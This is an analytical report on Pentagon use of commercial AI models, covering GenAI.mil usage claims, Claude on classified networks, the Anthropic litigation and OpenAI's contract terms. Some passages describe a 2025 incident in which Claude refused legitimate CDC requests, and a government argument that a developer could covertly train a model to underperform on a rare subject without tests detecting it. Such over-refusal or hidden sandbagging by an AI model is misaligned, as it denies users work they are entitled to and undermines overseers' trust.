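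The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated the daily figure and also wrongly credited the portal with 80,000 users at launch. Michael had said there were 80,000 AI users in December. Mazol dated the same number to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, and said these people used "homebrew" models built at the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. On either date, the 80,000 were users of the older tools. Comparing them with everyone who has ever opened GenAI.mil overstates the growth.

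### Two million in a week

The September figures contradict each other more directly. The portal can't have had more than 2 million users in one week if only 1.7 million people had ever used it, as Mazol said two days before Graham's report.

Mazol's figure may have been out of date. Stanley had given nearly the same one 12 weeks earlier, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok had probably brought in new users. If the true total had passed 2 million by late September, both officials could have been quoting real data from different months. Alternatively, the weekly figure may add up the users of each model. For example, if 1.2 million people used Gemini in a week, 600,000 used ChatGPT and 200,000 used Grok, the sum would be 2 million, but there would be only 1.2 million people if everyone who used the newer models also used Gemini.

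The weekly figure is consistent with Mazol's half a million, because many people may use the portal only once or twice a week. If the weekly figure counts people, it would be the best evidence of widespread use that the Pentagon has given. But it needs to be defined before it can serve as evidence, because two-thirds is a surprisingly large share for a single week in a workforce that includes mechanics and infantry.

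The companies describe the figures even less accurately. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". The same day, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put unique users at just over one million and said 3 million people would be able to use ChatGPT. OpenAI had counted everyone who would have access as a user, which nearly tripled the figure. Marcuse made a smaller change in August when he called the 1.7 million "active users", a term that normally means people who have used a product recently.

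### ChatGPT and Grok against their promised dates

When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini, according to Vincent. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok more than eight months later but never added Claude, because of its dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon and OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added to GenAI.mil, without giving a launch date. Tucker reported that work on a version for sensitive data began that month. In June, OpenAI forecast a launch in "early July", which was about eight weeks too early. ChatGPT launched 203 days after the announcement. Marcuse wrote that the whole portal, with Gemini, had taken 54 days from order to debut.

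A former defense official who had worked on such tests told Tucker the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for the model, with its own computing power and records of what each user may see. The National Security Agency meanwhile looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out. These steps explain why the work took months, but not why a forecast made about three weeks before the expected date was off by eight weeks. OpenAI may have finished its own part on time and misjudged how long the agencies would need.

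The forecast for Grok was off by more. *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations* (Chu, 2025) reported the Pentagon's announcement on 22 December 2025 that its staff would have access to xAI's models "as soon as early 2026". That phrase gives only the earliest possible date, so the Pentagon had not strictly promised anything, but most readers would have expected Grok by spring. Tucker's article on the morning of 31 August noted that Grok had still not been formally deployed. The Pentagon announced its deployment later that day, 252 days after the December announcement.

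By then the product had a new name, "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the company behind it SpaceXAI. Someone looking for Grok's launch date could easily miss it by searching the Pentagon's releases for "xAI".

Grok launched on GenAI.mil in August, but Edwards (2026) wrote in *Cameron Stanley* in July that the Pentagon had already expanded the portal to include xAI's product. Edwards also listed OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and others as companies whose technology the portal hosted for classified work. Edwards had apparently confused GenAI.mil with the separate agreements that the Pentagon signed in May for its classified networks. The day after the August launch, Lopez listed only three products on the portal in a Pentagon News article, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

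The evidence for the August launch is strong. The Pentagon announced it as already completed, and in September Vincent spoke to officials who had tried the new models. However, the first version had fewer features than people who use ChatGPT at home might expect. It offered chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up for a particular job), "with additional features sequenced over time". The official name, ChatGPT Mil, doesn't identify which OpenAI model the product uses, so the launch date is not evidence of how new that model was.

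### Agents, with and without a programming interface

The Pentagon also counts "agents" that staff have built on the portal, and these figures are even harder to reconcile. On 23 April Glassman said staff had built 100,000 in two weeks. The 1 May press release raised this to "hundreds of thousands", which should mean at least 200,000. Two weeks later, Stanley testified that over 60,000 had been deployed. CDAO wrote "hundreds of thousands" again on 23 June, but a week later Stanley, who ran that office, gave the figure as more than 100,000.

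Some of these figures may count every agent ever started, and others only those that still exist or that colleagues can use. The lowest figure comes from written testimony to Congress, where officials have the most reason to be careful. None of the figures measures how many agents people used more than once, so a sailor who makes a practice agent in a training course and never opens it again could add one to the total.

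In September an unnamed official gave Vincent a very different account: "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." An API, or application programming interface, lets software send requests to a model without a person typing each one. The official also could not use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. The article opens with a Navy photograph from 23 July of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

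Both can be true because "agent" has more than one meaning. Marcuse says the agents on GenAI.mil are built with "no-code or low-code development tools". A user typically writes instructions in plain English, adds some documents and saves the result as an assistant for one kind of task. Stanley's examples were of this sort, including an agent that searches the US Code and one that gives guidance on the law of armed conflict. Software developers usually use "agent" to mean a program that takes several steps by itself in other systems, such as reading new emails each morning, looking up the answers in a database and drafting replies. Such a program needs a connection to the inbox and the database, and the official had neither an API nor access to email through the portal.

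The official may also not have known about the no-code tool or been trained on it. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. The task force can reach only some of the workforce at a time. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes it as working with the 82nd Airborne Division and other units. Either way, "100,000 agents" is not good evidence that the Pentagon has 100,000 programs working by themselves.

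### Praise, complaints and what an audit could test

Officials have mostly supported their claims about productivity with anecdotes. Michael cited a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours without AI and five with it. Glassman recalled a short-staffed team that used the portal for such a report and called the result its best in five years. CDAO wrote that users were "cutting many tasks from months to days". Michael and Glassman did not name the reports, so outsiders cannot compare them with earlier editions. Glassman conceded that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word.

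Users have been less uniformly positive. About a week after the launch, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported mixed reactions and many questions. In September, the official who couldn't build agents told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, and warned the department not to "oversell where we are". Another official was enthusiastic and had forbidden staff to bring in work they had not run through AI at least once. That order might well improve their work, but it would raise the usage figures even if it didn't.

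These accounts come from a handful of people, and the two who spoke in September were anonymous. The official who prefers Claude may do unusual work, and government computers can be slow for reasons unrelated to AI. But Glassman and Michael promote the portal as part of their jobs, so their anecdotes are no stronger as evidence that it saves time.

All the published user totals come from the Pentagon. Some were included in Stanley's testimony to Congress, but that does not verify them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, or the Pentagon's inspector general could check the totals against the sign-in logs. Either office would need to count each person once across all three models, state who is eligible, and report how many people used the portal in a given month and on how many days.

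Auditors could check the agents in the same way by counting those that someone other than their creator had used in the past month. Time savings would be harder to measure. Auditors could give similar assignments to two groups of staff, let only one group use GenAI.mil, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which group produced them. Five of the six military services had adopted the portal as their main AI platform within two months of its launch, so it may be hard to find a comparison group that hasn't already used it.

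## Claude on classified military networks: press reports and court records

The Pentagon never added Claude to GenAI.mil, but it was already using the model elsewhere, including on classified networks, before the portal opened. For more than a year, the public knew of this mainly from company announcements and press reports, some based on unnamed sources. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the government, and both sides had to describe the deployment in court. Their filings and a later remark by a senior Pentagon official confirm that the military used Claude on classified systems. The evidence that it used Claude in particular operations is much weaker.

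### From a partnership to reports of combat use

Anthropic wrote in its complaint that partnerships like the one it announced with Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024 had brought Claude into the classified systems of the Pentagon and other agencies. Anthropic's first direct agreement with the Pentagon's central AI office, the July 2025 award, called for the company to identify possible uses first and design a prototype later. The award is therefore poor evidence of classified use, which came through contractors.

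In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the basic undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, since March 2025. A footnote in Anthropic's complaint dates the public announcement of Claude Gov to June 2026, three months after the company filed the complaint. The year must be an error for 2025, which would mean the Pentagon had been using the model for about three months before the announcement.

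In early 2026, press reports based on unnamed sources went further, saying that Claude was used in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later in the conflict with Iran. On the record, the military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could include Claude, but the phrase also covers software that spots vehicles in satellite images, so the statement doesn't confirm that Claude was used.

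The best evidence about Venezuela is a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote on 2 March to explain why Anthropic was a security risk. He objected that during active military operations Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology "in our warfighting systems". In a later court declaration, he said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Michael was trying to show that Anthropic was unreliable, and he had no obvious reason to invent a use of its product, so his memo is good evidence that the military used Claude to support some operation.

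The evidence linking Claude to Maduro's capture is weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a federal appeals court mentioned the Venezuelan operation in its opinion, but only when describing media reports that Anthropic had put into the record. According to those reports, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. The opinion therefore does not independently confirm that Claude was used in Venezuela.

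Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use in question, and the government did not dispute this in Lin's court.

Neither the memo nor Lin's ruling describes what Claude did. The phrase "in the operation" would cover both an analyst asking it to summarize intercepted messages and a planner asking it to rank targets. Anthropic's complaint lists general capabilities that could apply to almost any headquarters on any day: processing complex data, identifying trends, reviewing documents and helping officials make urgent decisions.

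### The two restrictions and the order of 27 February

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses", and later made the same demand for every deployment of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave.

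The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not limit the military beyond what the law already does. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander with minutes to decide would hardly have time to do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions. She also noted that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

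On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would treat Claude as a danger by issuing a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential by invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

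Anthropic refused on 26 February, and President Trump issued his order to all federal agencies the next afternoon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for that ban. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

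The court record also shows that NNSA went further than the contract review its spokesperson had mentioned in early March. According to Lin's summary, NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. She doesn't specify whether the orders covered the tests of Claude's nuclear weapons knowledge, but they make it less likely that the tests continued.

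### The newspaper article behind "only"

In its complaint, Anthropic described Claude as "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely deployed and used frontier model, and the only one on its classified systems. The footnote cites a *New York Times* article of 18 February 2026. Anthropic had reason to cite a newspaper about its own product, because it knows which models it has supplied but not which ones its competitors have, and the Pentagon is unlikely to publish a full list. The word "reportedly" also let the lawyers use the claim without vouching for it.

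A complaint states what the plaintiff hopes to prove. Lawyers sign it, but normally no one swears that its facts are true, so it is weaker evidence than a sworn declaration, and for this claim it is no stronger than the newspaper report.

Better support came from Michael, Anthropic's opponent, who Vincent reported told journalists in September 2026 that it had been a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". He was arguing for more suppliers, which gave him some reason to exaggerate, but he had no wish to flatter Anthropic. He cannot have meant the whole Pentagon, because Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil since December 2025. Even for classified systems, his remark does not rule out small trials of other models that nobody relied on.

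The claim that Claude was the most widely used model is harder to believe. By 2 February 2026, 1.1 million people had used GenAI.mil, where Gemini was the only frontier model. Claude would have needed more users than that on the Pentagon's other systems. The claim may still be right if "widely" refers to the number of separate systems, since contractors had built Claude into many of their products, but most readers would take it to mean the number of people.

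An unnamed Pentagon source gave indirect evidence of how deeply the military had come to depend on Claude. In February, the source told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to a passage Anthropic quoted in its complaint. The source was threatening Anthropic, and admitting dependence weakened the threat.

### What Anthropic can see, change or switch off

Sworn statements are most useful on the technical question of what Anthropic can do to a model that the military is already running. Michael's memo warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, contradicted this in a declaration.

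According to Ramasamy, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud host and the Pentagon test the model before approving it. Once installed, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. An improved version has to be trained as a new model, which the Pentagon can test and decline to install. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

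Lin found that the government had offered nothing to rebut this account and had backed away from its claim about access. "Undisputed" here means only that the government's lawyers did not contest the facts, not that an independent engineer inspected the network. Their silence is still stronger evidence than a press office's refusal to comment, because the Pentagon controls the systems and would have benefited from showing that Anthropic had a hidden way in. The Pentagon had also begun auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim in court that the audit had found any.

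The government instead argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. This argument is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behaviour that a model learned in training. If a developer trained a model to give poor answers about one rare subject, tests that left out that subject would not detect the flaw.

The government's lawyers also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice. The incident still shows that a model's training can obstruct a customer's work without a remote switch or bad intent.

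Lin answered that the risk is not specific to Anthropic, since many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the Pentagon arguing that it did not trust Anthropic.

According to Ramasamy, Anthropic can't read the prompts, so it can't tell the public from direct knowledge whether the military used Claude in Venezuela. That may be why one of its executives was asking a contractor. Anthropic also can't check whether the Pentagon respected the two restrictions, which Lin described as purely contractual.

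| Statement | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems | Anthropic's complaint, citing a newspaper | Allegation, later supported in part by Michael |
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Michael's memo | Official assertion that the government later backed away from |
| Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | Ramasamy | Sworn statement that the government did not rebut |
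| The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 | Lin, relying on a declaration | Undisputed fact in a court ruling |
| The military used Claude in the capture of Maduro | Press reports in the court record | Press report |

### "First" and "only" on classified networks

Anthropic has also called itself the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But in May 2024, six months before the Palantir partnership, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran that service, but this is a weak defense of Anthropic's claim because Anthropic also relied on other companies to reach its classified customers.

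Both announcements show that a service was offered, but neither gives the date an analyst first used it for secret work. Microsoft announced its service first, but analysts may have used Anthropic's first. Determining which was used first would require the date of each authorization and the first entries in each usage log.

The word "only" in the complaint applies to the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026. The OpenAI models on Venado run on a DOE network, so they don't contradict it. The shorter claim "the only frontier model on classified networks" would be hard to defend because it also covers Venado, though one could argue that o3 was no longer a frontier model by then.

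Microsoft's service is a harder case because several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), are part of the Pentagon. If one of them was using GPT-4 or a successor for secret work in February 2026, the claim was false even in its narrow form. Michael's remark about relying on one model makes this less likely, but he may have been thinking of military commands rather than intelligence agencies. In any case, the claim was soon out of date, because in May the Pentagon made agreements with other suppliers for its classified networks.

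### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case under section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because no important facts were in dispute. She held that the government had misused the law, since openly refusing a contract term does not make a company a saboteur, and that it had also punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

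The government's conduct counted against it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It decided the case on 25 September under a broader procurement law from 2018. Judges Katsas and Rao sided with the Pentagon, and Judge Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law covers the risk that anyone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority thought Anthropic's control over Claude's training was enough.

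Anthropic told the judges it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't make do with AI systems "trapped in amber". Henderson argued that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and being called a security threat.

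Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an otherwise careful entry in a database of court cases, describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic "did" fall within the law's definition of a risk. The entry evidently omits the word "not", so a reader who relied on it could get her position backwards.

The two courts disagree less about the deployment than their results suggest. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Both courts treated Claude as part of the Pentagon's systems, and neither found that Anthropic could access a running model. They differed on whether the ability to shape the next version counts as a supply chain risk, which depends mainly on how each law is worded. The September ruling therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic ever interfered with Claude or planned to.

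Neither court had to decide which operations Claude had supported. The strongest judicial statement on this comes from an earlier order of 8 April, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges wrote that in 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This was background in an order about temporary relief, not a finding based on evidence about particular missions. "In connection with" could also include paperwork done far from combat.

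On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could overturn the designation, but it would probably add little to what the public knows about how the military used Claude, because appeals judges normally work from the existing record.

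### Ninety per cent moved by September

On 10 September 2026, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete and that the rest was on track to finish by the end of the month. Vincent also quoted him as saying that all the work on Palantir and its Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". His remark incidentally confirms that Maven had run on Claude, which the Pentagon's July 2025 announcement had not disclosed.

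It also makes the press reports about Iran more plausible, because Maven supports military commands and may still have been using Claude when the conflict began. But "months ago" is too vague to show which model Maven's users had on a given day, let alone what they asked it to do.

Michael did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. If he meant systems, 45 out of 50 could have moved, for example, while the remaining five handled half of all prompts. If he meant prompts, dozens of rarely used systems could still have been running Claude. He introduced the figure with "I'd say", which suggests it was an estimate.

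He was also speaking after the 180-day deadline that the Pentagon's chief information officer set in early March for the department to remove Anthropic's products, which passed in early September. Lin's March injunction may have complicated the timetable, but the other designation remained in force throughout.

Lin cited news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model, in about April 2026, while other parts of the Pentagon were removing Claude. If those reports are right, the Pentagon could have replaced every copy of Claude Gov on its command networks while the NSA still used an Anthropic product. Michael's figure may or may not have included the NSA.

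His statement is good evidence that most of the move had happened by 10 September, since he was directly involved and gave a figure short of 100%. He offered only a forecast for the last tenth, and the Pentagon's launch dates for ChatGPT and Grok are a reason not to treat such forecasts as results. Firm confirmation that the move was complete would be a dated, preferably sworn, statement from the chief information officer that no classified system still ran an Anthropic model.

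## The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with OpenAI and other companies

To stop using Claude for classified work, the Pentagon needed other models to replace it. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply one. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and it added an eighth that afternoon. These announcements establish which companies agreed to take part, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies had installed or what limits they had secured.

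### A $200 million ceiling and $2 million committed

OpenAI's classified agreement grew out of its 2025 prototype award, one of four awards each with a $200 million ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists about $2.0 million in obligations to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling, in a record last modified on 31 March 2026. Obligations are money the Pentagon has legally committed to spend. The record doesn't list payments, so OpenAI may have received less.

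The other three awards began in the same way. HigherGov lists an initial obligation of $1,999,998 for both Anthropic and Google. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reports the same figure for AIQ Phase, which xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* identifies as the legal entity behind xAI. The Pentagon therefore committed just under $8 million at the start of four agreements with a combined ceiling of $800 million. The Anthropic and Google records date from August 2025, so the Pentagon may have added money since then.

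The Pentagon described the $200 million in two ways. CDAO called it a ceiling when announcing the four awards, as did Anthropic and Google vice president Kelly (2025) in their own announcements. But in its contract notice, the Department of War gave OpenAI's award "a value of $200,000,000". *Washington Technology*, a trade publication, then ran the headline *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

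OpenAI's record was modified a month after the company agreed to classified work, but the award's potential value had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work from another budget, or the database may be incomplete. Poulson, a journalist who covers military technology contracts, points out that other transaction agreements, the type of award OpenAI received, are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. A much less publicized OpenAI agreement, to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, has a ceiling of $3.5 million, but HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated, which is more than the recorded commitment under the $200 million award.

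### What the companies agreed to do in 2025

The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a relationship that goes beyond selling software. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in crisis simulations and forecast the risks of future models. The Pentagon could in turn brief them on military missions and threats.

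Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The Pentagon argues in the contracts that the companies know best what their next models will be able to do. Both points seem right, and they would support having someone outside the companies check the forecasts.

These documents are good evidence of what the companies promised to build and discuss. But the work was on prototypes, and a prototype contract can be completed without any soldier using the result.

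### Eight companies, but not eight models

The May announcement covered Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle, which was added late. SpaceX was on the list because it had merged with xAI, the maker of Grok. Reflection is a start-up that Nvidia backs.

"Deploy on classified networks" means something different for each kind of company:

- **Model makers (OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection).** The Pentagon can run a copy of the company's model on an approved machine, where staff can send it questions.
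- **Cloud hosts (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle).** The company provides computers and software on which a model can run, and the model may belong to somebody else.
- **Chip suppliers (Nvidia).** The company's processors do the calculations, and its name on the list need not mean that staff can use a chatbot from Nvidia.

The categories overlap because Google also runs a cloud business and Nvidia also publishes models. A single deployment can also involve several of the eight companies. In March, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* relayed a report that OpenAI had signed an agreement with Amazon covering classified government work. If the Pentagon runs an OpenAI model on Amazon's servers with Nvidia's chips, all three companies can truthfully claim a deployment even though staff have gained only one model.

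*Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, judged the agreements with cloud companies less significant than the earlier ones with OpenAI and Google. It argued that model makers' terms determine how the military can use AI. This is mostly right, although a cloud company can decide which models its customers can choose from.

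The eight companies were also at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson said some were on contract and others were still finalizing the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon didn't disclose when the models would be available or how much it was paying, if anything. Breaking Defense nevertheless wrote that all eight companies' AI was "now approved" for secret and more highly classified networks. DefenseScoop asked whether all of them had been authorized and got no reply. The press release said only that the companies would "provide resources to deploy", which doesn't establish that any of them had installed anything.

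### Evidence that the models are in service

The launch of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil in August doesn't show that either model is used on classified networks, because that portal is unclassified. The evidence for classified networks is weaker and varies widely between the four model makers.

| Model maker | Latest specific evidence | Date in 2026 | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Press report of technical problems in the move to ChatGPT | 1 May | Agreed, with the move under way |
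| Google | The same report, about Gemini | 1 May | Agreed, with the move under way |
| SpaceX | Sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief | 15 June | Used in a named operation, on an unnamed network |
| Reflection | Pentagon announcement | 1 May | Agreed |

The New York Times reported that the Pentagon wanted to switch quickly to ChatGPT and Gemini but had run into "growing pains and technical problems", and that intelligence analysts still depended on Claude. The technical problems suggest that someone was at least trying to install or use the new models. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete, so other models were very probably doing classified work by then. His figure doesn't show how much of that work went to OpenAI and how much to Google or SpaceX.

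The February agreement was new because OpenAI made it directly with the Pentagon. OpenAI's o3 was already on a classified network at Los Alamos, and Washington Technology had reported in July 2025 that Microsoft's version of OpenAI's technology was approved for the highest classification level. Some of the press nevertheless treated the agreement as OpenAI's first classified work. For example, Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, wrote that the company had previously supported only unclassified government work.

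Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, swore that the "Grok Gov Model" had enabled American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes the statement, and *Elon Musk's Grok AI Used In US Military Operations Against Iran* (Rana, 2026) reports that Grok was used within Maven. Stanley's is the only sworn, public statement in the Pentagon cases that links a named commercial model to a named combat operation. Grok was probably running on a classified network, since Maven handles secret intelligence, but Stanley didn't identify one.

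Stanley credited Grok with making the operation more efficient, whereas the article's headline says it was used to "launch thousands of missiles". He described a rate of about one target every three minutes. Grok could have contributed by ranking targets or by drafting reports and planning supplies. Stanley listed reports and logistics among its functions.

Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because the government submitted his statement to protect an xAI data centre near Memphis from a lawsuit over air pollution. His account is also hard to reconcile with others. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command responsible for the Middle East used Anthropic's models in the same war, including to identify targets. Michael's later remark about relying on one model also points to Anthropic's Claude. Maven may have offered both models during the war,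 in which case Stanley gave Grok sole credit for a shared result. Usage logs from those 96 hours would show which tasks each model was used for.

### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, supported them with two paragraphs from the contract. After criticism, OpenAI added two more clauses on 2 March.

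| Subject | Published wording, in brief | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational needs and safety protocols | Who decides whether a disputed use is lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them where law or policy "requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
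| High-stakes decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
| Private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring under some constraint |
| Police work | None, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | The exceptions in those laws |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Data on Americans collected unintentionally |

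OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the weapons clause that is supposed to protect it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) made a similar point about the public statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His phrase "human responsibility for the use of force" was close to existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and fell short of Anthropic's demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

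The additions of 2 March made the surveillance terms considerably stronger. The new text addresses government purchases of location records and other personal data from brokers, which the first version didn't mention. However, it covers only "deliberate" tracking, so it may not apply when a search aimed at foreigners also turns up Americans. OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise isn't in the contract language OpenAI quoted, so readers have only the company's summary of it.

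Critics asked what would happen if the government changed the rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this for one document, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites as dated 25 January 2023. The phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" are undated. Another part of the contract may tie them to a date, but on the published wording alone, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that they mean the law and policy in force at the time of use.

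### "More guardrails" than Anthropic

OpenAI wrote that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It cited both the contract's prohibitions and other safeguards. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would control its own "safety stack" (the layers of software that screen a model's inputs and outputs), and staff with security clearances would be "in the loop".

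The safety stack is OpenAI's best argument. The company says it can run and update classifiers to verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic's head of public sector swore that his company could not see or block prompts on its classified deployments. If OpenAI can do what it describes, it has a means of detecting violations that Anthropic lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own stack, which is some evidence that the Pentagon accepted the principle. But Altman said this a few hours before he announced the agreement, and the report relied on OpenAI's account of the talks.

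The cloud-only limit is a restriction, but OpenAI overstates what it prevents. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself or on a computer near it, which the agreement does not allow. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. It also reported that a team in a Pentagon drone competition planned to use OpenAI models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI said this complied with its policies. A person gives the orders in that design, but it shows that a model can be part of a weapon system without steering the weapon.

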